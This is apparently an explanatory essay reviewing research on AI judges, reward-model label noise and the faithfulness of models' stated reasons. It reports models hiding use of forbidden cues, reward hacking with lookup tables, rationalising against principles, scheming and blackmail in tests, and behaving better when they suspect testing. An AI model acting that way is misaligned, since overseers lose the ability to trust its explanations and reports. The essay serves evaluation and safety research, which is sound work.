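Companies can replace human raters with AI judges. Wu had fifteen models choose between responses in 200 pairs and explain each choice, then calmly told them they had preferred the response they rejected and asked them to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

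Wu then repeated the test with the explanations removed, leaving only each model's choice visible. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time and one accepted the claim less often than before, so DeepSeek-R1's large increase is not typical. Its original choice was also still visible, so it may have been deferring to the user rather than failing to find out what it had chosen. Such deference was strong in another condition, where a message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better. The median model then switched 91.4% of the time.

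In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models can also favor their own answers too much. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then let it reconsider, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model of known accuracy. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. In an easier task, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had planted, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. The bias toward the visible answer disappeared when they told Gemma that it came from another model.

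Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of its verdict and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the judge should now be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

sure, and should keep its verdict. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not in such cases unless it had started out about 96% sure. Contrary advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

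A company that asks an AI judge to double-check its own scores may therefore get a different result depending on whether the judge sees its first score, who it thinks gave that score, and whether anyone has objected, even though none of these changes the explanation it is scoring. Presenting the first score as another model's work might help, since that removed the bias in Gemma, but that test was about city latitudes, so it is weak evidence about how models judge explanations.

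### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment measured how much damage wrong labels would do. The usual method fits scores r so that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward margin is the difference between the scores a reward model gives two responses. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random, then tested them on comparisons with unaltered labels. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin in a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it in a model with 2 billion. But the smaller model's accuracy, or how often it scored the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 with 30%.

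The formula explains most of this. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A. The fitted margin is then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If someone reverses 22% of the labels, A wins 0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.2 = 67% of the time, and the margin falls by half to 0.70. A still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. If every margin halved, the model would still rank all responses the same way, so a halved margin is not harmful in itself.

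Reversed labels do harm when they change the ranking, and accuracy can hide that too. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its preference in about 11% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. When Wu reversed the labels of the closest 30% of pairs, where human judgments are probably least stable, the model changed its preference in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest 30% were reversed.

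The correlation between the scores and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random. If the same happened with labels for well-justified decisions, a company could be rewarding explanations for being long.

In a final test, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 responses. With half of the labels reversed, the labels contained no information, so the models' picks were no better than random. The scores of the chosen responses still rose with the number of candidates, but the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of two whatever the scores measure.

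These experiments show how vulnerable reward models are to wrong labels, but they don't show how many real labels are wrong. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but two people can disagree about which response is better without either being wrong. Both reward models were also small, and the larger one tolerated more wrong labels.

### What a judge needs besides the text

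Suppose an AI rejects a job candidate and cites a two-year gap in practice. A judge who sees only this explanation can reward it for being relevant, clear and consistent. A judge who also has the candidate's file can check that the gap exists and that the job requires recent practice. These checks help the judge decide whether the rejection was justified, but not whether the gap caused it.

To reward a model's actual reasons, the judge needs to know what the model does in other cases. Sometimes a list of past decisions is enough, as with the model that nearly always answered with the same letter. Otherwise, someone has to change a detail, such as the name, run the model again and give the judge both results.

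That can take many runs, because a model may decide differently each time it reads the same file. Du and colleagues calculate that when the outcome is evenly balanced, comparing two sets of 50 runs can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 392 runs on each side, so a company could need nearly 800 runs to learn whether a name changed one candidate's chances that much. Testing many candidates a few times each would be a more efficient way to find the average influence of names, but it wouldn't show why the model rejected this candidate.

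Some researchers already give reward models this kind of causal information. A judge who has it must still assess separately whether the factor that changed the decision was a good reason to reject anyone.

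## Experiments that train models with rewards on answers and explanations

In the worked example of the hiring manager's note, a model got the highest reward by using forbidden information without mentioning it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up much the same situation with real language models. They measured how much a forbidden cue influenced the models' answers and, separately, how often the models disclosed using it in their explanations.

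### A maths book with a forbidden solution

In the first task, a model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The model is told not to use the solutions.

In the second task, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence. In one example, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing good things about "his" or "her" services. The researchers tell the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions, then count how often it picks the stereotypical pronoun.

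Each task has a control without the cue. For the maths problems, the researchers replaced the relevant solution with a solution to an unrelated problem. For the sentences, they replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Comparing the answers to the two versions shows how much the cue influenced them.

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and two ready-made reward models scored its responses. Ferreira and colleagues first checked how one of these reward models assigned scores. It gave correct maths answers high scores, but lowered the score if the response admitted using the book of solutions. This penalty disappeared without the instruction against using the solutions, so the rule meant to stop the cheating also created an incentive to hide it.

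They applied the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, so any effect comes from the reward model's choices. In preference training, the language model writes ten responses to each prompt and learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, as described in the first section. The table gives the best-of-N results with the larger reward model.

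| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Maths: correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Maths: difference | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Maths: admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotypical, with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotypical, without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: difference | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
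| Pronouns: admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Maths accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while admissions fell, but the rise in accuracy is not in itself evidence that the answers relied more on the solution, which would suggest more hidden cheating. Accuracy rose even more when the solution was missing, presumably because the reward model can often detect correct working, so the difference between the two versions shrank.

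Accuracy also had less room to rise when the solution was present. With one response, the solution removed 43% of the errors the model made without it (18.8 of 43.6 points). With the best of 16 responses, it removed 70% (15.0 of 21.4 points). Reliance on the solution therefore shrank when measured in points of accuracy but grew when measured as a share of errors removed. Either way, most of it stayed hidden, since the solution added 15 points of accuracy and fewer than 2% of the explanations mentioned it.

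On the pronoun task, reliance on the cue clearly grew, but there is weaker evidence that the explanations left this out. Naming the profession raised the share of explanations that acknowledged a stereotype by about as much as it raised the share of stereotypical answers (22.2 points against 20.9). Those acknowledgements may not have been in the responses that the profession changed. They are also hard to count. The labels from the language model used to count them matched the researchers' labels on 79% of a sample of pronoun responses, compared with 95% for maths. Because the language model that generated the responses hadn't changed, the extra stereotyping must have come from the reward model, which was given the same sentences and seems to have scored the stereotypical pronoun higher.

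Preference training does change the language model, and its maths result is clearer. After training with the larger reward model, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.6% with the forbidden solution but only from 56.7% to 57.7% without it, so most of the improvement depended on the solution. Admissions of using the solution also rose, from 1.6% to 4.3%, but by less than reliance on it did.

Reliance on the cue grew in seven of eight comparisons across both tasks, both reward models and two ways of reading off the model's answer, though the amount varied a lot. On the pronoun task, the share of answers in which the model followed the stereotype only when the profession was present, and didn't admit it, rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one reward model and fell from 13.7% to 13.2% with the other.

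### Showing the reward model a comparison

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model the information it had lacked. For each response, they ran the language model again without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a confession, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK", to the original response before the reward model scored it. A stricter version added the confession only if the cue favoured the original answer and not the new one. Neither version required retraining the reward model or examining the language model's internals.

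With best-of-16 sampling, the stricter version lowered maths accuracy from 93.6% to 87.5%, which closed 41% of the gap between having the solution and not having it. On the pronoun task, it closed 71% of the gap. The simpler version closed 9% on maths and 32% on the pronoun task. Adding the confession to every response did very little, so the improvement came from attaching it to the right responses.

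However, the explanations hardly became more honest. Admissions rose from 1.7% to 1.8% in maths and fell slightly on the pronoun task, from 30.3% to 29.0%. The researchers added the confession whether or not the explanation had already admitted using the cue, so models gained no more from admitting it than from hiding it and getting caught. As in the worked example with an audit, the penalty discouraged models from using the cue but did not reward them for admitting it.

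The remedy worked less well in preference training. The stricter version reduced the influence of the cue by an average of 6.9 points on the pronoun task, but only 2.4 points in maths. One reason may be false alarms. If a model solves a problem honestly but would get it right only 70% of the time without the book, the comparison run will go wrong 30% of the time, and the honest answer will then receive a false confession. More comparison runs would make this rarer but take more compute. Both versions require the developer to know what the cue is, and the stricter one also requires knowing which answer it favours.

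*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for repairing faulty code so that it passed a set of visible tests. The model could fix the code properly or write a table of the expected outputs, which would pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Changes to the training that made the final code depend more on the written reasoning also made the model state much more often that it was using a table, but it kept using one. This is almost the opposite of what Ferreira and colleagues found, which was less cheating with about the same amount of disclosure.

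### Arguing around written principles

Rewarding only a model's decisions can also distort its reasoning. Howe and Carroll, whose training method the first section described, trained Llama 3 8B, another small model from Meta, on two tasks. In one, it recommended either a reward now or a larger one later. In the other, it recommended either a safe option with a middling outcome or a risky one that might turn out better or worse. A model earned 1 point for recommending the option the researchers had chosen to reinforce and nothing for the other. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, its reasoning didn't affect the score.

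After training, the researchers gave each model written principles that called for the opposite choice. For example, a model rewarded for recommending immediate payoffs was given principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed these principles less often and increasingly distorted them in their reasoning to fit the choice they had learned to make. In one case, a model recommended the immediate reward and played down the larger one by saying "I may not even need it in a year".

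The researchers trained one model to prefer safe options and another to prefer risky ones. Each argued for its preferred options under principles that favoured the opposite, so the principles can't have led either model to its choice. The reward is a much better explanation, but in the examples, neither model's reasoning mentioned having learned a preference from it.

To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 of the same responses. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point in 46. All 50 responses came from one stage of the now-or-later task, so agreement might be lower elsewhere. Gemini also had access to the principles, and may have given some responses a high rating just for breaking those principles. A human using the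 same scale could make the same mistake.

The set-up may also have encouraged excuses. The prompt asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles, so much of what followed was rationalization in the strict sense. When another version of the prompt simply told the model to follow the principles, the model did so more often, but compliance still fell during training in most of the tasks. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary between runs.

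The models' reasoning also led weaker automated readers to approve answers that they rejected without it. Scoring the reasoning directly isn't a reliable fix, because penalising bad reasoning can remove it from the text without changing the behaviour.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Developers sometimes train models on rationalizations deliberately. They may have many questions with good answers but no record of the reasoning, so they give a model each question with its answer and ask it to write the steps that connect them. They then train a second model on this text. The first model's reasoning can't have produced the answer, because the model was given it at the start, but the second model will have to reason without seeing an answer.

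Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, trained models on text of this kind for 100,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, saw its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, fall from 70.0% to 33.3%. A larger Qwen model's score fell from 73.3% to 56.7%.

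Backward reasoning may explain only part of this drop. Peng and colleagues point out that their training questions contained no maths comparable to the competition's, and training on any narrow set of questions can make a model worse at others. To separate the two causes, they would have needed to train the same model on ordinary forward reasoning about the same questions and give it the same maths test. They made a similar comparison on a smaller set of questions, using a test of open-ended answers, and found little difference, with forward reasoning scoring 45.2 and backward reasoning 44.0.

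They also compared different ways of writing the backward reasoning. In their own method, the first model outlines steps such as planning, inference and evaluation, without the results, and then expands the outline into full reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% on the maths competition after training on this text, and 44.2% after training on text from a model that had specialised in the method. Both scores are higher than 33.3%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 33.3% and 40.0% is two correct answers. The advantage is more convincing because the method also did better than the standard one on every other test they report.

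The most surprising finding concerns an obvious remedy, which is to tell the first model not to reveal the answer until the end. To test it, Peng and colleagues measured how much seeing the answer helped predict each piece of the reasoning:

dependence = average of [H(next piece | question, text so far) − H(next piece | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the answer makes the next piece of text much easier to predict, the reasoning depends heavily on the answer. The second score measures how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

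| Instruction to the first model | Words shared with the answer | Dependence on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 |
| The same, in stronger terms | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made the text look slightly less like a rationalization but depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear, and suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Their measurements don't test that explanation. Text that avoids stating the answer might simply be harder to predict for a reader who doesn't know the answer. Either way, a reviewer who looked for early mentions of the answer would have been reassured by the text that depended more on it.

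### Training models to reason from principles

The results so far are mostly discouraging, but they come from experiments in which the reward conflicted with a rule or the reasoning came after the answer. AI companies have also trained models to reason from written principles before they act, and the models' conduct has improved a great deal.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced an influential version of this method. OpenAI put the relevant safety rules in the prompts of a reasoning model that had no safety training, and collected responses whose reasoning referred to the rules. It filtered these responses with a reward model that could also see the rules. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining responses, so that the model learned to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trained the model further with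 rewards from the same reward model.

In one example, a user sends a coded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes it, works out which rule applies and refuses. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, an earlier model, both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that only looked suspicious. This is encouraging because a model that had only learned to refuse more often would have done worse on the harmless requests. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, including its ability to reason at length.

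*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how other developers have copied the method by training a smaller model on reasoning written by a stronger one. The smaller model therefore starts by imitating what were, at best, the stronger model's genuine reasons.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) applied the method to deception. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The rules banned covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, and allowed no rationalization to override the ban. Training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Different researchers built the more than 180 test situations independently of the training situations. The trained models quoted the rules in their reasoning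 and applied them to new cases.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of good reasons from the effect of good actions. It tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when that would help it achieve a goal. The model did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included more active reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

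The AI resisted the forbidden action in both sets of examples, so copying the right action can't easily explain the difference. But the researchers produced the better examples by instructing a model to be transparent, follow established norms and leave important decisions to people. Those instructions may have changed what the AI did in place of the forbidden action, as well as how it explained itself.

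Another result is harder to attribute to copied behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The AI in these conversations never faced a temptation itself, yet they improved the model's own conduct as much as the examples of resisting temptation had, with about a tenth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered, since the misconduct rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. In these experiments, rewarding or demonstrating good reasons improved the model's decisions, not just its explanations.

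### Better conduct and its causes

A model may behave better after learning to cite a principle, but not because of the principle. Suppose a company trains its hiring model to begin each assessment by quoting a rule that names are irrelevant, and names then influence its decisions less. Quoting the rule may lead the model to disregard names. Or training may have reduced the influence of names directly, and the model would make the same decisions without quoting the rule. The model may also have learned to recognise test files and be careful with those. The company would see the same decisions and explanations in all three cases.

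OpenAI found evidence for the third possibility. Its models became more aware of being tested after the training against deception. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. So the models sometimes behaved well because they thought they were being tested, although the rules gave no such reason. Deception also fell by much less in more realistic conversations, from 31.4% to 14.2%. Awareness of testing is one possible explanation for the smaller drop, but OpenAI warns that the comparison isn't exact because it measured deception differently there.

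Some of Kutasov and colleagues' other results fit the second possibility. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced misconduct, and so did adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises, even though the model didn't need the tools. The stories at least included their characters' reasons, but the tool descriptions contained no ethical principles. A model's conduct can therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with the principles it cites. The researchers suspect that a broad change in the model's character explains part of the improvement, but say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

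Training can also improve a model's behavior in the tested situations but not elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the tests, and the model almost never committed blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models trained on broader material. A principle that governed its decisions should have applied in both kinds of situation.

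Researchers can test whether a principle influences a decision by changing it or removing it from the reasoning. The few such results from trained models suggest that reasoning influences decisions somewhat, but often not much. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained to choose between actions in a simulated household was right 86.5% of the time with its written reasoning and 80.75% without it. *Why2Speak* found that the content of the reasoning had a modest effect after controlling for its format. Mentioning a consideration in an explanation is even weaker evidence that it affected the decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), when a probability in a scenario was raised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Some of those mentions may still have been sincere,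 since a model can give weight to a consideration without changing its decision.

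## Tests that change the input and compare the stated reason

Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned the higher probability in its explanations, but the higher probability usually made no difference to its decisions. Researchers could tell only because they had also run the scenario with a lower probability. The same procedure can test any factor that a tester can add to an input or remove from it. The tester runs the model many times with the factor and many times without it, treats the difference in decisions as the factor's effect, and then checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the factor when it mattered.

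### Separating an effect from chance

As Du and colleagues calculated, a few dozen runs can reliably detect only large effects. If a hiring model rejects a candidate in 18 of 30 runs under her own name and in 15 of 30 under another, the difference is 10 percentage points. But its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is about 13 points.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how this issue affected OpenAI's own tests. They ran each problem 30 times with a cue and 30 times without it, and kept every problem in which the cue seemed to make the expected behaviour more common. But a cue with no effect passes that check about half the time. A stricter check might use a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold in statistics, but weak cues would then pass only when chance exaggerated their effect,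 so the effects that passed would look larger than they are. The researchers now use a random 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 40% to measure the effect, so that luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

### Cue tests since 2023

Barez and colleagues describe the best-known early tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, and they never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

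These percentages depend heavily on the cue. In another test that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, on 445 logic puzzles, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of its explanations that left out helpful hints may still have been accurate, because a model doesn't need a hint for a puzzle it can already solve.

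Current models often work as agents that read emails and files in which nothing is labelled as a hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave the model evidence of the user's political views, either as a short summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history, and placed it in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

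They then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned those views. All fifteen models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the views from raw material. As a share of all cases, answers that followed the user's views without the reasoning stating that decision were also more common when the evidence came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. Misreading can't easily explain these omissions, since all eleven models that took a separate comprehension test identified the views correctly more than 80% of the time.

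However, the answers matched the user's views in only 43–58% of the cases that counted. Each question had two sides, and the researchers supplied evidence for each equally often, so a model that ignored the evidence and took a side might match the user about half the time. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which the model took a firm side without the evidence, but they checked this with a single matching response. Some of the unexplained agreement may therefore be coincidence.

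### Scoring the stated reasons

Suppose a tester runs each of 1,000 cases with and without a cue, using a model that always gives the same decision for the same input. The cue changes the decision in 200 cases. The model's stated reasons include the cue in 50 of those 200 cases and in 40 of the other 800.

| | Cue changed the decision | Cue didn't change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the cue | 50 | 40 | 90 |
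| Model doesn't name it | 150 | 760 | 910 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real influences that the model names, here 50/200 = 25%. Specificity is the share of cases without an influence in which the model names none, here 760/800 = 95%. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a closely related score that omits the square root. That score would be about 0.24 here and would rank models in the same order.

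Multiplying the two measures gives a score of zero to any model that always names the cue or never names it. Simple accuracy penalizes such models much less. The model in the example gives an accurate account of the cue in 81% of cases, but a model that never named the cue would be accurate in 80%.

An overall mention rate can also understate the justification gap. The cue changes the decision in 200 of 1,000 cases, and the model leaves it out of the explanation in 150 of them, a gap of 15 points. Subtracting the overall mention rate of 9% from 20% gives only 11 points, because 40 of the 90 mentions are in cases where the cue didn't change the decision.

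A second model might mention the cue in 200 cases, the same number in which the cue changes its decision, and so seem to have no gap. If those mentions are spread evenly across all cases, only 40 of them fall among the 200 changed decisions. The second model then has a recall of 20%, a specificity of 80% and a geometric mean of 0.40. This is worse than the first model's score, even though the second model mentions the cue more than twice as often.

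The scorer also has to decide what counts as naming the cue. A model might write, "The note recommends rejection, but I will judge the CV on its merits," which mentions the note but denies that it matters. If the note then determines the decision, counting that sentence as an admission would reward the model for a false statement.

### Answers the cue didn't cause

Real models don't decide the same way every time, so a tester usually can't tell which decisions the cue changed. Suppose a model picks option B in 20 of 100 runs without a cue and in 50 of 100 runs with a cue that suggests B. At least 30 of those 50 answers are due to the cue, but the model may have given the other 20 anyway, and the tester can't tell which ones those are. Studies of the detergent experiment on students had the same problem.

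Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculate how much this uncertainty matters. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the suggested answer with and without the cue, and T the share of the suggested answers in which the reasoning reveals the cue's influence. They define

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

and show that recall on the answers the cue really caused lies between

(T + R − 1) / R and T / R

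or between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range.

In the example, R is 0.6, so the cue caused 30 of the 50 answers. Suppose the model names the cue in 25 of the 50. If all 25 mentions belong to the 30 answers that the cue caused, recall is 83%. If 20 of them belong to the other answers, only 5 remain, and recall is 17%. More runs would measure the rates more precisely but wouldn't eliminate this range. The two limits are equal only when the model never gives the suggested answer without the cue, which is a good reason to suggest answers that a model wouldn't otherwise choose.

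Many published scores use the upper limit, the value most favorable to the model. Fu and colleagues found that this can mislead people about the effect of training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to describe how cues influence it. On one set of logic problems, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while a score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. Both scores improved in most of the other comparisons.

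The limits on recall can move apart when the model follows the cue less often, even if its explanations stay the same. Suppose training weakens the cue's effect in the example, so that the model picks B in 40 runs instead of 50, and it still names the cue in half of them. The cue caused 20 of these answers and may not have caused the other 20. The 20 mentions could all fall in either group, so recall could be anything from 0 to 100%, compared with 17% to 83% before.

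### Before and after training

A low score after reward training doesn't show that the reward caused it, because the model may have given incomplete reasons before training too. To find out, the tester has to run the same cases on the model before and after training, with the same scorer. The table continues the 1,000-case example and shows three possible outcomes of training.

| | Decisions the cue changes | Of those, cases where the model names it | Unnamed influences | Recall |
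|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| After: more hidden use of the cue | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| After: same use, better disclosure | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| After: much less use of the cue | 60 | 6 | 54 | 10% |

Recall alone would be a poor guide here. The last row has the lowest recall, even though the model's decisions have improved most there and the number of unnamed influences has fallen by almost two-thirds. In the row above, which has the highest recall, the cue still changes one decision in five.

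Even a clear change might not be due to the reward for justifications, since any further training can alter a model. A fair comparison needs a second copy of the original model, trained for as long on the same cases but rewarded only for its decisions. If that copy ended up with 200 unnamed influences, 50 of the 90 extra ones in the table's second row would have appeared anyway, and the reward for justifications would account for the other 40. The tester should also repeat both kinds of training, because two runs with the same reward can produce different results.

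In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with the maths book, subtracting the share of explanations that admitted using the forbidden solution from that solution's effect on accuracy gives a rough gap of 16.5 points before preference training and 19.6 points after it. Most of the gap was there before preference training, so someone who tested only the trained model might wrongly blame the reward for all of it.

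Following a score through training can also produce a false alarm. In one of OpenAI's tests, cues encouraged a model to give wrong answers on purpose, and a monitor tried to detect this from the chain of thought. The monitor's score fell late in a long training run, as if the model had learned to conceal this. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped responding to the cues. The test was counting ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones, so the chain of thought showed no intent to answer wrongly. When they changed how they selected problems, fewer than 10% qualified from about step 600 onwards, which was too few to report a score.

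*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) similarly followed two models through training. Alongside the score, it tracked their ability at the tasks and separately measured whether their answers depended on their written reasoning. These extra measurements help distinguish a model that has become more open from one whose explanations merely mention more of the prompt.

### The excuse test

A tester can sometimes detect a hidden influence without knowing what it is. Suppose a company uses a model to choose between two suppliers, X and Y. In the first version of each order, X is cheaper and Y is faster. The second version swaps their prices and delivery times.

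If only price and speed affect the model's choice between two suppliers, swapping those attributes between the suppliers should also swap how often the model picks each one. A model that picks the cheaper supplier 70% of the time would pick X in 70% of orders when X is cheaper and in 30% when X is faster. The two rates should sum to about 100% regardless of how much weight the model puts on price.

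Suppose the model instead picks X in 80% of orders when it is cheaper and in 78% when it is faster. It explains the first set of choices by saying that cost matters most, and the second by saying that fast delivery is worth paying for. Each explanation would seem reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that order. But if the company ran 100 orders in both versions, the model must have picked X both times in at least 58 of them (80 + 78 − 100), so something other than price and speed favoured X. The experiments in which people avoided a disabled stranger or preferred a male job candidate rely on the same reasoning.

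With 100 orders, chance would usually move the sum by less than 10 points, so it could easily explain 105% but not 158%. The test doesn't show why the model favours X. The reason might be the name, or just that X comes first in the list, as with the stockings on the right of the table. The company could find out by swapping the names and the list positions separately. Even if the sum is 100%, the model may still be biased. If it favours X for orders from one office and Y for orders from another, the two biases can cancel out, so the company should check the sum for each office too.

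*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found excuses of this kind in loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. Each application had two versions that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first version, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the second, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

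The average effect is well established, but a single pair of responses is weaker evidence that religion changed the decision. The researchers collected one response to each version, and a model can reach opposite decisions on two runs of the same application. Suppose the decision changed in favour of minority religions in 10 of 100 applications and against them in 6. The net effect would be 4 points, but chance could account for 12 of the 16 changes, six in each direction, and in those cases the model would have been right not to mention religion. The 12.4% may therefore understate how often the model mentions religion when it affects the decision.

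### Searching for influences nobody planted

The idea of testing religion came from a language model. Arcuschin and colleagues showed it 30 applications and asked what might influence the decisions. Their system then wrote paired versions of the applications, tested each suggested influence on progressively larger samples and dropped any that the tested model often cited as a reason. They used the system to test seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. It found known influences, such as gender and race, and some that earlier researchers hadn't tested, such as an applicant's Spanish proficiency and the formality of their writing.

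In the hiring task, every unmentioned gender effect favoured women and every unmentioned race effect favoured Black candidates, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. These effects are small, and across all three tasks the margin of error included zero for about a third of the influences the system reported. The system also treated saying that something was "not a factor" as mentioning it, so it would miss cases where a model denied a real influence.

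Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start with unexpected behaviour and look for its cause. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags anything unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question that a separate model can use to count the behaviour. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and runs the model again after each edit to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. A judge then checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

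CHIVE found that Google's Gemma 3 27B made a mistake about a short piece of code. The function multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down and adds a number called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

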